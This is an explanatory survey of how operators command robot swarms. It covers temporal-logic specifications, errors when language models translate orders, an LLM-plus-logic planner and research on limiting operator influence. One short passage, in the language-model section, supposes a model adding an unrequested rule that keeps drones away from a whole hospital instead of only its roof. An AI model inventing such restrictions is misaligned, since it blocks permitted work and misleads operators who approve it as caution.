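Temporal logic is a way of writing statements whose truth can change over time, which suits orders about what robots should do first, keep doing or avoid. The version that robot planners use most, linear temporal logic (LTL), divides time into steps and has three main operators:

- □p, or "always p": p is true at every step.
- ◇p, or "eventually p": p is true at some step, now or later.
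- p U q, or "p until q": q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.

The sign ¬ means "not".

LTL has no short way to count robots. A formula for "at least two of the ten drones" has to list all 45 possible pairs. Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay (2018), in *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics*, add a bracket for this purpose. [p, m] is true when at least m robots satisfy p, whichever robots they are. The order could then become

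- (¬[elsewhere, 1]) U [school, 1]
- □[bridge, 2]
- □¬[roof, 1]

where "elsewhere" covers every search area except the school. No drone enters another search area until one is at the school, at least two drones are always near the bridge, and there is never a drone on the roof.

Only the ban on the roof works as written. The formula for the school becomes true as soon as a single drone arrives there, even if it searches nothing, and the others are then free to go elsewhere. To fix this, the designer needs a label that becomes true only when the search is complete, and has to define "complete". The formula for the bridge has no solution if the drones take off from somewhere else, because "always" includes the first step. Replacing □ with ◇□, which means "from some step onwards, always", gives the drones time to get there but sets no limit on how long they take. The formula also sets only a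 minimum number of drones, so all ten could gather at the bridge. Adding □¬[bridge, 3] would cap the number at two.

Moving an operator into or out of the bracket also changes the meaning:

| Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|
| ◇□[bridge, 2] | From some step on, at least two drones are near the bridge, but they can swap places with others. |
| [◇□bridge, 2] | At least two drones go to the bridge and never leave. |
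| □◇[bridge, 2] | Two drones are near the bridge together again and again, with gaps of any length. |
| [□◇bridge, 2] | Two drones each keep returning to the bridge, perhaps never at the same time. |

Only ◇□[bridge, 2] lets drones take turns recharging while the bridge stays under watch. If every drone must visit a charging station regularly, [◇□bridge, 2] can't be satisfied unless one is near the bridge.

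A formula can even differ from the English sentence published with it. In an emergency example by Sahin and colleagues, ten robots must keep off a fragile bridge until they have inspected it from both sides. The formula is (¬[B, 1]) U ([B₁, 1] ∧ [B₂, 1]), where ∧ means "and", B is the bridge, and B₁ and B₂ are its two ends. It requires a robot at each end at the same step. A robot that inspected one end and then the other wouldn't satisfy it, although most people would probably say it had inspected the bridge from both sides.

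### What the planner can guarantee

The planner in that example divides the area into a 10 by 10 grid. For each robot, cell and step, it has a variable that is 1 if the robot is there and 0 if it isn't. Some constraints on these variables describe possible moves, such as one cell at a time. Others come from the formula, such as those that keep robots off the roof by setting the variables for every roof cell to 0 at every step. A standard optimisation program then looks for values that satisfy all the constraints, and these values give each robot its path. Each path ends in a loop that the robot can repeat forever.

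Sahin and colleagues prove that any set of paths this method finds satisfies the formula, as long as the robots move in step with one another. They also prove that if the formula can be satisfied, the method will find a set of paths that does so once the planner considers enough steps.

Real robots don't stay in sync. In the first plan for the ten robots, one region that had to be empty from time to time was empty for only one time step, so one late robot could have broken the rule. A second version of the method holds each condition for longer, so the plan still works if robots get up to two steps apart. Adding this tolerance made planning take about 34 times as long with the general form of the constraints, but only about a fifth longer with a form designed for grids. Robots in the Robotarium then followed the tolerant plan without communicating with each other, while an overhead camera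 tracked them.

For identical robots, a simpler version counts only how many are in each place. Planning for 500 robots took about as long as planning for 10. Because this version doesn't track individual robots, it can't require the same two drones to stay at the bridge or produce plans that tolerate delays.

A central computer makes all these plans in advance, and the guarantee depends on its model of the world. If a drone crashes near the bridge or the flood closes a route, the guarantee does not apply until the computer makes a new plan.

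### Why the proof doesn't cover the sentence

The planner proves that its paths make a formula true, but not that the formula means what the coordinator said. If the translator writes [bridge, 1] instead of [bridge, 2], or attaches the label "bridge" to a footbridge, the proof is still sound, but it is for the wrong task.

Extending the proof to the sentence would require an exact statement of what the coordinator meant, which is what the translator was supposed to produce. Software can catch some mistakes by translating the sentence twice and comparing the results, but both translations may contain the same mistake. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) notes that researchers can score translations where a correct formula already exists, but a new domain has none.

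This gap is clear in language models, which learn the form of a logical language more easily than they learn to preserve meaning. The survey reports that more than 96% of their translations into PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, had correct syntax, but on one benchmark only 25% to 34% had the right meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a small model with supporting tools wrote well-formed LTL 93% of the time and correct LTL 39% of the time. A model twice the size got up to 79% right. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found that current models are accurate enough to be useful in practice, especially when a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span.

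The remaining mistakes are often plausible. In the same study, one requirement allowed the person who started a call to talk and everyone else only to listen. The models often wrote a formula for the speaker and left out the listeners, or the reverse. A translator that did this with the coordinator's order might keep two drones at the bridge but leave out the school.

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), which draws on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems, describes a model that misread "unless" as a simple "not", when the requirement meant that a rule held until something happened. Suppose the coordinator had wanted the drones to stay off the hospital roof unless somebody there signalled for help. Under the "until" reading, one signal lifts the ban for good, but under the "not" reading, the ban returns as soon as the signalling stops. The "until" reading also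 needs care, because in standard LTL p U q is false if q never happens. A planner would have to guarantee that somebody signals, which it can't do.

One safeguard is to show the formula to a person. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people, some of whom knew formal logic. Each participant saw 30 setups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can include exact times and quantities. They had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game. On average they were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

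People did worst at the most important task, which was spotting specifications that allowed plans that lost the game. They were wrong about these more often than right, though they usually recognised a valid specification. Writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a decision tree made no significant difference. Participants who knew formal methods did better but tended to be overconfident, and people were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors.

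The task was harder than checking a short order because participants had to work out every plan that a specification allowed. Still, an operator would probably notice a mistake sooner on a map that marks the chosen bridge than in a formula.

### Language models

A language model can accept the coordinator's order as it is. Turning it into robot tasks then takes several steps, which one model or several programs may perform:

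- Parsing: The model splits the order into a search that comes first, a watch that needs two drones, and a ban.
- Grounding: It matches each name to something on the map. The town may have two schools, and a footbridge as well as a road bridge.
- Decomposition: It breaks "search the school" into steps that drones can perform, such as circling the building and filming the upper windows.
- Allocation: The model or a separate optimiser chooses the drones. Two go to the bridge, which leaves up to eight for the school.
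- Checking: Software rejects impossible actions, and the operator looks over the plan before the drones carry it out.

*SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) divides the work between four language-model modules. The first builds context from keywords, the second recognises what the user intends, and the third plans tasks and adapts them to what the robots are doing. The fourth suggests whether the user should communicate by text, voice or direct remote control.

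Grounding errors can go undetected in the later steps. If the model wrongly picks the footbridge, the two drones still fly there and stay, the count is right, and every action is on the approved list. A formula in which "bridge" refers to the footbridge is also true. Only someone who knows which bridge the coordinator meant can catch the error.

A model can also add a condition that nobody gave. If an operator tells it to keep drones off the hospital roof, it might keep them away from the whole hospital, perhaps because many texts describe hospitals as places to protect. The drones would then miss patients waving from the upper windows. The operator could easily approve such a plan because the extra rule looks cautious.

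Some errors happen before the model receives the order. Majeed and Majid compared two programs for translating speech into English, using commands in nine European languages. The programs scored 0.46 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 for overlap with a reference translation. Much of the mismatch with the reference may be harmless rewording, but a translation can also overlap heavily and still be wrong, such as "under the bridge" instead of "near the bridge". The faster program took about four seconds for each command.

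### A system that joins the two

*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses logic to decide the order of tasks and a language model to work out how to perform each one. The robots respond to emergencies at a chemical plant by putting out fires, rescuing injured people, repairing equipment and containing leaks.

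The system first expresses the mission as LTL formulas. Some cover tasks known in advance, and others have the form □(event → ◇response), which means that every event the robots observe eventually gets a response. Software converts each formula into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for the tasks that may come next. For the coordinator's order, the automaton would start in a state where the school was the only place the robots could search. Completing that search would lead to a state that allowed the other searches. A planner follows these arrows as it assigns tasks to groups of robots, and prefers plans that finish early and use few resources.

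The language model then turns each task into steps. It receives similar plans from a library, along with the map, the robots' abilities and what they have observed. It first analyses what it knows about the task, then works out the constraints, and finally writes one or more sequences of steps. If a step needs something the robots haven't found, such as water, the system adds a search for it. An optimiser picks a sequence, assigns its steps to robots and updates the assignment as the mission continues.

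The operator can intervene by correcting the label on an object, discussing a plan with the language model by text or voice, dragging tasks from one robot to another, or drawing an area to explore. In one simulated gas fire, the best plan needed a metal mesh. After a drone had spent two minutes looking for one, the system switched to a plan that used water. The drone found water within 35 seconds, and a ground robot fetched and sprayed it in another 30 seconds.

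In the main simulation, one operator supervised 40 robots of five types for 11 minutes. The system divided 41 tasks into 155 steps, and the robots met every constraint on the order of the steps. In a harder comparison with other methods that use language models, the system completed 96% of tasks, while the best alternative completed 76%. It finished 72.6 tasks on average, while the next best method, which combines a language model with an optimiser, finished 31.3. The alternatives that relied on language models for everything failed mostly when they wrote the steps or assigned them to robots.

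Chen and colleagues report 100% accuracy in putting tasks in a valid order. For the reasons in the previous subsections, that result concerns the formulas and doesn't measure how often they matched what an operator wanted. The general rule for events also sets no deadline, so a rescue that started an hour late would satisfy it, although the planner's preference for finishing early makes such a delay unlikely.

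People did much of the checking. Without human verification, the plans' quality score fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks fell from 97.6 to 57.4. Removing the library of earlier plans lowered both slightly more, to 5.4 and 47.3. The operator in the 11-minute simulation used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds. That is a lot for a system meant to need only occasional guidance, although many of these actions were quick confirmations of what the robots had seen.

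The system made planning easier. Eighteen volunteers, fifteen of them without relevant expertise, planned missions with and without it. Non-specialists took 48 seconds to plan with the system and 101 seconds without it, and their plans were better when they used it. On a questionnaire, participants rated their workload 49% lower with the system. Their stress, based on heart rate and skin measurements, fell by about 11%. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents the 49% figure as the drop in physiological stress.

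A test in a model plant measuring 16 by 14 metres used eight real robots: two drones, four with wheels and two with legs. They completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. Three operators supervised the robots and used the interface about 50 times in each trial, so the test doesn't show that one person can direct a large group this way. A motion-capture system, which would not be available in a real emergency, helped the robots locate themselves.

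Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the planner assumes robots can reliably perform steps such as fetching water, which is difficult for today's legged robots on rough ground. The planner also needs constant communication between a server, the operators' tablets and the robots. A flood or a chemical fire could easily cut those links.

### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US military now wants this kind of translation for large mixed fleets. It has worked on spoken commands for years. One Army system, the Joint Understanding and Dialogue Interface, used statistical classifiers to infer from a conversation what soldiers wanted, according to Maritime Magazines' *Team Players*. A more ambitious effort began on 13 January 2026, when the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, opened a contest with up to $100 million in awards (*DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous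 Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge*, 2026). The winning software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into actions by whatever mix of vehicles the commander has.

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations behind the contest, wanted people to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The coordinator's order shows how hard it can be to sort a sentence into those categories. A searched school is an effect, and the ban on the roof is a constraint. "First" could be about timing or priority, and the difference matters if the school is unreachable. Two drones near the bridge are a means to an effect the coordinator didn't mention. If the aim is to warn people before the bridge collapses, one drone with a good camera might be enough, but the software can't determine that from the order.

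The contest runs in rounds, or sprints, of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail one can't enter the next. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the selected companies. According to unnamed sources, OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets.

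That limit leaves other software and people responsible for the drones' actions, but the translation can still determine where the drones go. If the coordinator says "the school" and the translator picks one of two schools, every later step will follow that choice unless somebody checks it.

Google told the government on 11 February that it was leaving the contest, although its proposal had been among the successful ones, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records that Bloomberg reviewed indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

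In its latest update, on 19 November 2026, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced that the programme had advanced and said it would publish the results when the contest ends, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reports that evaluators tested entries live and considered whether they reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. Neither article gives a figure for how often the software misunderstood an order.

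## How much influence the operator should have

Even a perfectly translated order can be wrong. Suppose the flood coordinator sends eight drones to the school, but everyone there left an hour ago, and on the way one drone passes people on a factory roof. Drones that follow the order strictly will fly on, while drones that give more weight to what they see will stop at the factory, even if the coordinator had a good reason for choosing the school. The designer has to decide beforehand how far an order can override the drones' own rules.

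### Influence, authority and workload

Influence is how far the operator's input can override what the robots would otherwise do. It has no good general measure. In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall (2019) only compare designs. They say one design gives more influence than another if it lets the operator dictate more of what the robots do, and they admit that this is imprecise.

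Authority is the right to decide. The coordinator may have full authority over the drones but little influence, for instance if the coordinator's beacons affect only drones that happen to fly past. Somebody who hacked the radio link would have influence but no authority.

Workload is the effort the job takes, and it can change even when the operator's influence doesn't. In a study by Hunt and colleagues, people watched clips of drones and had no influence over them. They tended to report at least as much workload when the group had just shrunk by two drones as when its size had stayed the same. More influence can also reduce workload, because each command achieves more.

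Researchers call it shared control when the operator and the robots' own rules both shape what the robots do. With a single robot, software often blends the user's command with the robot's own plan. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) notes that designers must also decide when the robot should help and how control should shift over time. With a swarm, the operator's command competes with a decision that many robots are still making together.

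### The argument for a limit

Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, argue that a swarm should treat the operator's input as extra information, and not as an order that overrides everything else. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The operator may be misinformed, or too busy to follow the whole mission.
2. The robots have local information that the operator lacks.
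3. A swarm tolerates faults because no single member decides for the group. Strong input makes the whole group depend on one person, so that person's mistakes can disrupt its collective decisions.
4. The operator should therefore have enough influence to direct the swarm, but not enough to override it.

In one example, a swarm's base, or hub, lies in an area that will soon be dangerous. The robots can't sense the threat, so the operator places a beacon outside the area to draw their search for a new base that way. If the beacon is too strong, the robots search only around it and settle for a poor site when a better one is further away. If it is too weak, they may pick an otherwise excellent site that is still in the dangerous area.

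In the design by Crandall and colleagues, a robot may ignore a beacon by chance, every beacon expires, and the operator has to wait before placing another. These limits prevent a distracted operator from leaving the robots stuck in one place. They also sketch hypothetical curves of how fault tolerance might fall as the operator's influence rises.

The same paper shows why a swarm may need an operator. Its 100 simulated robots choose a new base by a method borrowed from honeybees. A robot that finds a site returns to the hub to advertise it, and it advertises a good site for longer. Other robots check the site and then advertise it too. When enough of them are at one site, they signal the rest to prepare, and the swarm moves there. In one test environment, 99.5% of the robots ended up at the best site. Only 3.3% did in another environment, where an adequate site was near the hub and the best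 one was far away behind traps and obstacles.

Better rules can correct some of this bias towards nearby sites. Robots find and check a nearby site sooner, so it gains supporters faster even if it is worse. Cody, Roundtree and Adams (2020), in *Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection*, made robots that return from nearby sites wait longer before recruiting others. They also made robots that favour distant sites recruit more often, so a site three times as far away as the nearest possible one gets three times as many recruitment attempts. Without an operator, the improved swarm was slower than the original but 57% more accurate when the best site was harder to evaluate. With an operator, it needed less influence from the operator and was 25% more accurate than the original on difficult choices.

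So the right amount of influence depends partly on how well the swarm decides without help. It may also depend on where the robots are. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) describes an operator who supervises four groups of 200 simulated drones that use the improved rules. The operator can communicate with drones only while they are in their hub.

### When the operator is wrong

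Ashcraft and colleagues tested the danger of a misinformed operator on a similar honeybee swarm, using two kinds of beacon. A weak beacon has an 80% probability of attracting an exploring robot that comes within its radius. A strong beacon also draws some robots out from the hub, and those robots ignore any site outside its radius. The difference grows during a run because most robots are later checking or advertising sites, which leaves few explorers for a weak beacon to attract.

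In one simulation, an operator with false information kept placing beacons on the same site. Strong beacons could push the swarm into choosing any site, however bad, but with weak ones it still chose the best site more often.

In one scenario, traps that destroyed robots surrounded the best site, and the operator, who didn't know about them, kept using beacons to call robots there. The swarm lost at least 80% of its robots when the beacons were strong and at most 21% when they were weak.

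The robots had no local knowledge of the traps for the operator to override, since a destroyed robot can't report what destroyed it. Weak beacons saved robots simply by sending fewer of them. The simulated operator also carried on regardless of losses that a person might notice.

Ashcraft and colleagues then wrote a module that automatically limits the operator's influence. When a strong beacon attracts robots from the hub, the module lets only one to five, depending on the beacon's distance, leave in that direction until some come back. If the first two drones sent to the school disappeared, a module like this could keep the other six at base.

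The researchers compared three designs, all with strong beacons: up to eight beacons at a time, one beacon, and one beacon with the module. They first tested the designs with two simulated operators. A stubborn one always put beacons on the site that looked best at the start, while an adaptive one switched if the robots reported a better site. Then 36 people each directed 100 simulated robots in three trials of up to 16 minutes. Their screens showed correct information in one trial, left out some sites, including the best, in another, and showed mostly wrong site qualities in the third.

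The table shows how often the swarm chose the best site. Without an operator, it did so in 34% of runs.

| Operator | Eight beacons | One beacon | One beacon with module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, stubborn | 33% | 34% | 52% |
| Simulated, adaptive | 46% | 42% | 63% |
| People, all trials | 69% | 61% | 50% |
| People, correct information | 50% | 92% | 75% |
| People, best site missing | 67% | 33% | 33% |
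| People, wrong site qualities | 92% | 58% | 42% |

The module gave the best results with both simulated operators and the worst with people. One reason is that people investigated, while the simulated operators put beacons only on the site they currently believed was best. People with eight beacons made about 20 placements a minute, compared with five or six in the other groups, and were more likely to explore the area and check what the screen showed. A limit on how many robots can leave protects the swarm from an operator who won't learn, but it also slows down an operator who is trying to learn.

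The module also made it harder to break ties. A swarm can stay split between two sites of similar quality, and people using the module had too little influence to push it towards either. Six of their 36 trials ended without a decision, compared with one of 36 for people who had one beacon and no module. Without these trials, the swarm chose the best site 60% of the time with the module and 63% with one beacon alone, so ties account for most of the gap between those two groups. With eight beacons the figure is 86%, so ties don't explain why that group did so much better.

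People with bad information did best with eight beacons, while people with correct information did best with one. This goes against the simple argument that operators should have less influence because they may be misinformed, which would predict that people with bad information do best with few beacons. An operator's mistakes matter less if the operator can discover them.

Too much influence seems to disrupt a swarm's collective decision even when the operator knows the right answer. With eight beacons and correct information, four of the 12 trials ended without a decision. Ashcraft and colleagues had already seen that operators could prevent the swarm from settling by constantly placing beacons, whether on many sites or on a single one.

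Each combination of design and information had only 12 trials. The overall ranking of 69%, 61% and 50% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29), but there is stronger evidence that the best design depends on the information (p = 0.024). The trials measured only whether the swarm chose the best site, so a designer with expensive robots might still want to limit how many can go missing.

People spent much of their time persuading the swarm to settle on a choice. Ashcraft and colleagues suggest that letting the operator make the final choice would save a lot of time and hardly change the quality of the decisions. This would give the operator more authority at the end but no more influence over the search.

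### What robots can see for themselves

Robots near an event can often respond before an operator has noticed it. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Human-Swarm Interaction* (2013). In five-minute missions, 32 people directed simulated robots that collected points from targets. The targets appeared in random places and lost value whenever no robot was close enough to collect from them. The robots had to stay linked to a base station by radio.

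Some participants used selection, drawing a box around robots and giving them one of seven behaviours, such as stopping, spreading out or going to a point. The same robots stayed selected as they moved. Other participants placed beacons, which gave nearby robots one of those behaviours until the participants removed the beacons.

Kolling and colleagues compared both groups with a simple autonomous swarm. Its robots wandered at random, approached any target they sensed and stayed until they had collected all its points. These are the average scores with 100 robots:

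| Maps | Selection | Beacons | Simple autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With obstacles | 719 | 590 | 695 |
| All five | 779 | 627 | 847 |

Simple autonomy scored highest overall because of the open map, where it collected 68% of the available points, compared with 49% for selection and 38% for beacons. Robots that wandered at random without approaching targets collected 64%, so the operators would have done better on that map by leaving the robots alone.

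Obstacles hurt the simple swarm much more than they hurt the operators. But on maps with obstacles, the 24-point lead of operators using selection is too small to mean much. As a share of the points available, the simple swarm was slightly ahead on average, with 38% against their 36%. A more advanced swarm, whose robots pushed each other apart and were drawn to targets, beat both groups of operators on every map. On a cluttered map that the operators had to discover as they went, it collected 56% of the points, while operators using selection collected 37%.

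The operators couldn't give enough instructions. Using beacons to copy the simple swarm's response to targets would have taken about 225 actions per mission, but the operators gave an average of 39 instructions. This supports the claim that robots should act on local information. However, the designers had programmed the autonomous robots to seek targets and had given the operators no such behaviour to use. The study therefore doesn't show how well people would direct robots that already respond to targets on their own, a combination that Kolling and colleagues recommend.

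Beacons affected more robots at once than selection did, and they performed worse. A beacon changed the behaviour of about 30 robots on average, and a selection changed about 10. Among people using beacons, those whose instructions reached more robots tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.45), but there was no such pattern for selection. A beacon also affects robots that enter its area later, including some that were doing something useful.

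Larger groups made this worse. Kolling and colleagues varied the number of robots from 50 to 200 but made each robot less capable in larger groups to keep the swarms' overall ability about the same. The simple swarm's score didn't change significantly with size. According to the fitted trends, operators scored about 120 points lower with selection and 220 points lower with beacons when they had 200 robots instead of 50. They didn't give more instructions in larger groups, so each instruction affected more robots and controlled them less precisely.

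Practice might change the comparison. An experienced operator who had helped build the system collected 72% of the points on the open map using selection, slightly more than the simple swarm's average. Using beacons, an experienced operator collected 55%.

### Adding the operator's map to the robots' own

A priority map offers a direct way to combine what the operator knows with what the robots know. Popović, Schlafly and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Team Benefits Under Time Pressure in a Virtual Reality Testbed*, added two maps together:

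φ = w_u·φ_u + w_a·φ_a

Here φ_u is the operator's map and φ_a is the map that the robots' software makes. Each map's weights add up to 1 before the software combines the two maps. w_u and w_a set how much each map counts, and Popović and colleagues set both to 1. Under ergodic control, the drones then distribute half of their time according to the operator's map and half according to the software's, so the operator's influence has an exact value, which is unusual.

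Suppose the coordinator's map puts 90% of its weight on the school, and the drones' own map, based on where they have seen people, puts 10% there. If the two maps count equally, the drones aim to spend 50% of their time at the school. If the coordinator's map counts three times as much, they aim for 70%. Adding the maps reduces the effect of a mistake but doesn't detect it, so even if the school is empty, the drones would still spend half of their time there when the maps count equally.

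Sixteen people tried this in a virtual-reality game, in which they collected treasure while adversaries chased them and three drones searched for people nearby. The player knew where the treasure was, information the drones did not have. The software's map gave weight to places hidden from the player and to people the drones had spotted in the last 15 seconds, so the drones also had information the player lacked. A player's score was the number of treasures collected plus three points for each remaining life.

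Each player tried five arrangements: no drones, a separate path drawn for each drone, the player's map alone, the combined map, and the software's map alone. They gave significantly fewer commands with the combined map than with their own map alone (p = 0.016) or with separate paths (p < 0.001). The comparison with separate paths is slightly unfair because players had to draw three paths before each of those trials. Popović and colleagues think players gave fewer commands because they relied on the software, which left them free to run or look for treasure.

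The effect on scores was less clear. The eight players with at least 1,000 hours of video-game experience did modestly better with the combined map, though the differences among the five arrangements were only marginally significant (p = 0.07). The eight novices did best with the software's map alone, which gave them no influence over the drones. The only significant difference in the novices' scores was between that arrangement and separate paths (p = 0.04). They scored lower on average with the combined map than with either map alone, but this could be due to chance.

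Even the evidence for a split between novices and experts is uncertain. The paper reports p = 0.017, but its test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.066, so either the p-value or the statistic is probably a misprint. The paper also defined experts by their experience with games, not with swarms.

Novices may need less influence until they have practiced more, but they might not like that. About 93% of the players who answered preferred to command the drones by shading areas, and only one, a novice, preferred giving no commands.

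### How many robots, and for how long

An operator can change a swarm by influencing many robots briefly or a few robots for longer. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues (2016) call the number of robots "span" and the duration "persistence". They argue for a basic trade-off between the two, although influencing too few robots may never change the group.

An operator can steer a simulated flock through a predator or a leader. A predator drives robots away, so it influences each one only briefly. Steering this way takes a lot of effort and tends to split the flock. A leader attracts robots, which then stay near it, so its influence keeps growing. This works well for moving a flock, but if the robots are circling in a ring, the leader eventually pulls the ring apart into a flock that follows it.

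The third way uses what Brown and colleagues call stakeholders, ordinary members of the group that respond to both the operator and their neighbours. In one version, the part of a stakeholder's movement that normally draws it towards its neighbours becomes

ρ·(direction to the operator's target) + (1 − ρ)·(direction to its neighbours)

which the software then rescales. The number ρ runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the robot ignores the operator, and at 1 the operator's target replaces its attraction to its neighbours. It still matches their heading and avoids collisions.

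Brown and colleagues used this rule to turn a flock into a ring, with 10 to 100 stakeholders and values of ρ from 0.1 to 1. The flock became a ring once there were enough stakeholders and ρ was high enough. But with many stakeholders and ρ at 1, the ring was less likely to last. The robots circled the target in a bunch, and when the operator's input stopped, they flew off as a flock again. A slightly lower ρ made the ring more likely to last, which is the most direct evidence that strong input can interfere with a swarm's own behaviour.

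The trade-off also appears when people steer the flock. In a pilot study with eight people, correcting a flock that had drifted 5 degrees off course took an estimated 5.3 seconds when 70 of the 100 robots were stakeholders, and 11.3 seconds when 40 were. If the time were inversely proportional to the number of stakeholders, 40 would have needed 9.2 seconds, so having fewer stakeholders slowed the correction slightly more than proportionally.

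In the main study, 33 people each tried to keep four flocks on target headings that kept changing. A flock counted as under control if it was within 5 degrees of its target at least half the time. On average, people controlled 2.9 flocks in the easiest scenario and 0.5 in the hardest.

The two scenarios in between help separate influence from workload. One had 70 stakeholders per flock and targets that changed quickly, and the other had 40 and targets that changed slowly. People controlled 1.7 flocks in the first and 1.5 in the second, which isn't a significant difference. But they reported significantly more workload with 40 stakeholders, scoring it 286 on a standard questionnaire compared with 254. Some of that extra workload may have come from seeing fewer robots, because the scenarios with fewer stakeholders showed only two from each flock instead of 20.

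Brown and colleagues describe their early attempts at a formal theory of the trade-off as inconclusive, so a designer can't yet calculate how many robots an operator should influence or for how long.

### Commanding a helper

Sometimes an operator can't command the swarm's members, as with birds or fish. Yadav and colleagues studied this case in November 2026 with a virtual-reality game in which 24 people used a robot helper to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen. The animals moved away from the helper when it came close and otherwise followed flocking rules.

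Participants either steered the helper with a joystick or gave it one of four commands: circle left, circle right, drive or stop. After a circling or driving command, the software kept adjusting the helper's path to the flock's outline and kept the helper outside the flock so it wouldn't scatter the animals. In 90 seconds, people penned an average of 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. Their workload was also lower with the commands, at 9.7 compared with 11.9 on a 21-point scale.

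When people used the commands, they had less influence over the helper's movements but got more of what they wanted from the flock. A designer can therefore reduce one kind of influence while increasing another. But the software had an important advantage because the drive command already included the pen's location. If the operator had wanted the flock somewhere else, that command would have taken it to the wrong place.

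Yadav and colleagues suggest that the commands also made performance less sensitive to how loosely the flock held together. The data don't establish this, since the commands' advantage didn't differ significantly between tight and loose flocks (p = 0.13). The study was also limited to a flat, empty field where the software could always detect every animal.

Despite the difference in scores, 10 of the 24 participants preferred the joystick. One said they liked having control at all times. Fourteen suggested a mixture in which the user would mostly give commands but could take over when needed. One participant wanted a button to widen the helper's arc, which was sometimes too tight. Yadav and colleagues recommend such overrides, especially for when a flock splits, but haven't tested them.

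An operator can also act as one member of the swarm. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), each participant steers one robot while the others run by themselves. That robot moves at the same speed as the rest and can broadcast the target's location after finding the target or receiving its location from another robot. The participant therefore influences the other robots only by passing on information.

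Limits can apply to one kind of harm and leave the operator otherwise free. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) does this for teams of drones that must stay in contact with one another. The operator can steer one drone or move the centre of the team, and the software keeps the team connected. Forces on the operator's control device show the state of those connections. In tests with 20 people, participants found moving the team's centre significantly more intuitive when they could feel these forces. An operator who feels resistance may be able to work out why the drones aren't following, whereas people using Ashcraft and colleagues' module had to infer its limits from how few robots left the hub.

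## When a command arrives too early, too late or too often

The same command can have very different effects on a swarm depending on when it arrives. If the flood coordinator orders the drones north and changes the order to east ten seconds later, some drones may still be turning north while their neighbours turn east. Kolling and colleagues warn that frequent changes of direction can break up a flock unless it regains cohesion between commands. Slow coordination and sensing errors make such a breakup more likely.

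A swarm has neglect benevolence if it does better when the operator waits before giving the next command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish this from neglect tolerance, which limits how long the operator can stay away and appears in the fan-out formula as neglect time. The same swarm can have both. A flock might need 20 seconds to agree on a heading, then leave the search area if nobody gives it a new one within five minutes.

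How long a swarm takes to settle depends partly on how a command spreads. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Sycara, 2016) compares two methods. In flooding, robots recognise that a command comes from a leader and pass it on unchanged. In consensus, they average their neighbours' headings without knowing which neighbour is the leader. In the paper's example, flooding took 20 iterations and consensus 4,000. Flooding also follows the operator's intent more accurately, but consensus tolerates errors better.

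### How long to wait

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) defines neglect benevolence mathematically. Given the swarm's dynamics, a measure of performance, a command and a goal, a swarm has neglect benevolence if, in some states, giving the command at once leads to a worse result than waiting.

Suppose the aim is to reach a new goal as soon as possible. If the operator waits t seconds, the total time is

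T(t) = t + S(t)

where S(t) is how long the swarm then needs to reach the new goal. Waiting helps as long as each second of it reduces S by more than a second. The best waiting time is the t that makes T smallest.

For example, a group of drones is 1,000 metres from its goal and each second covers 1% of the remaining distance, as in the move-to-centroid rule. The operator picks a new goal on the same line, 200 metres short of the old one. If the command goes out at once, the drones slow down as they approach the new goal and take 438 seconds to get within 10 metres of it. If the operator waits 161 seconds, the drones are exactly over the new goal when the command arrives. If the operator waits 300 seconds, they have overshot it by 150 metres and take 571 seconds in total.

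Waiting helps here because the drones fly faster while aiming for the more distant goal. At the start, each second of waiting saves 1.25 seconds of travel. If the new goal were 200 metres beyond the old one, each second of waiting would save only 0.83 seconds, so sending the command immediately would be faster. Drones that flew at a constant speed would gain nothing by waiting in either case. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the need to wait by changing the robots' rule.

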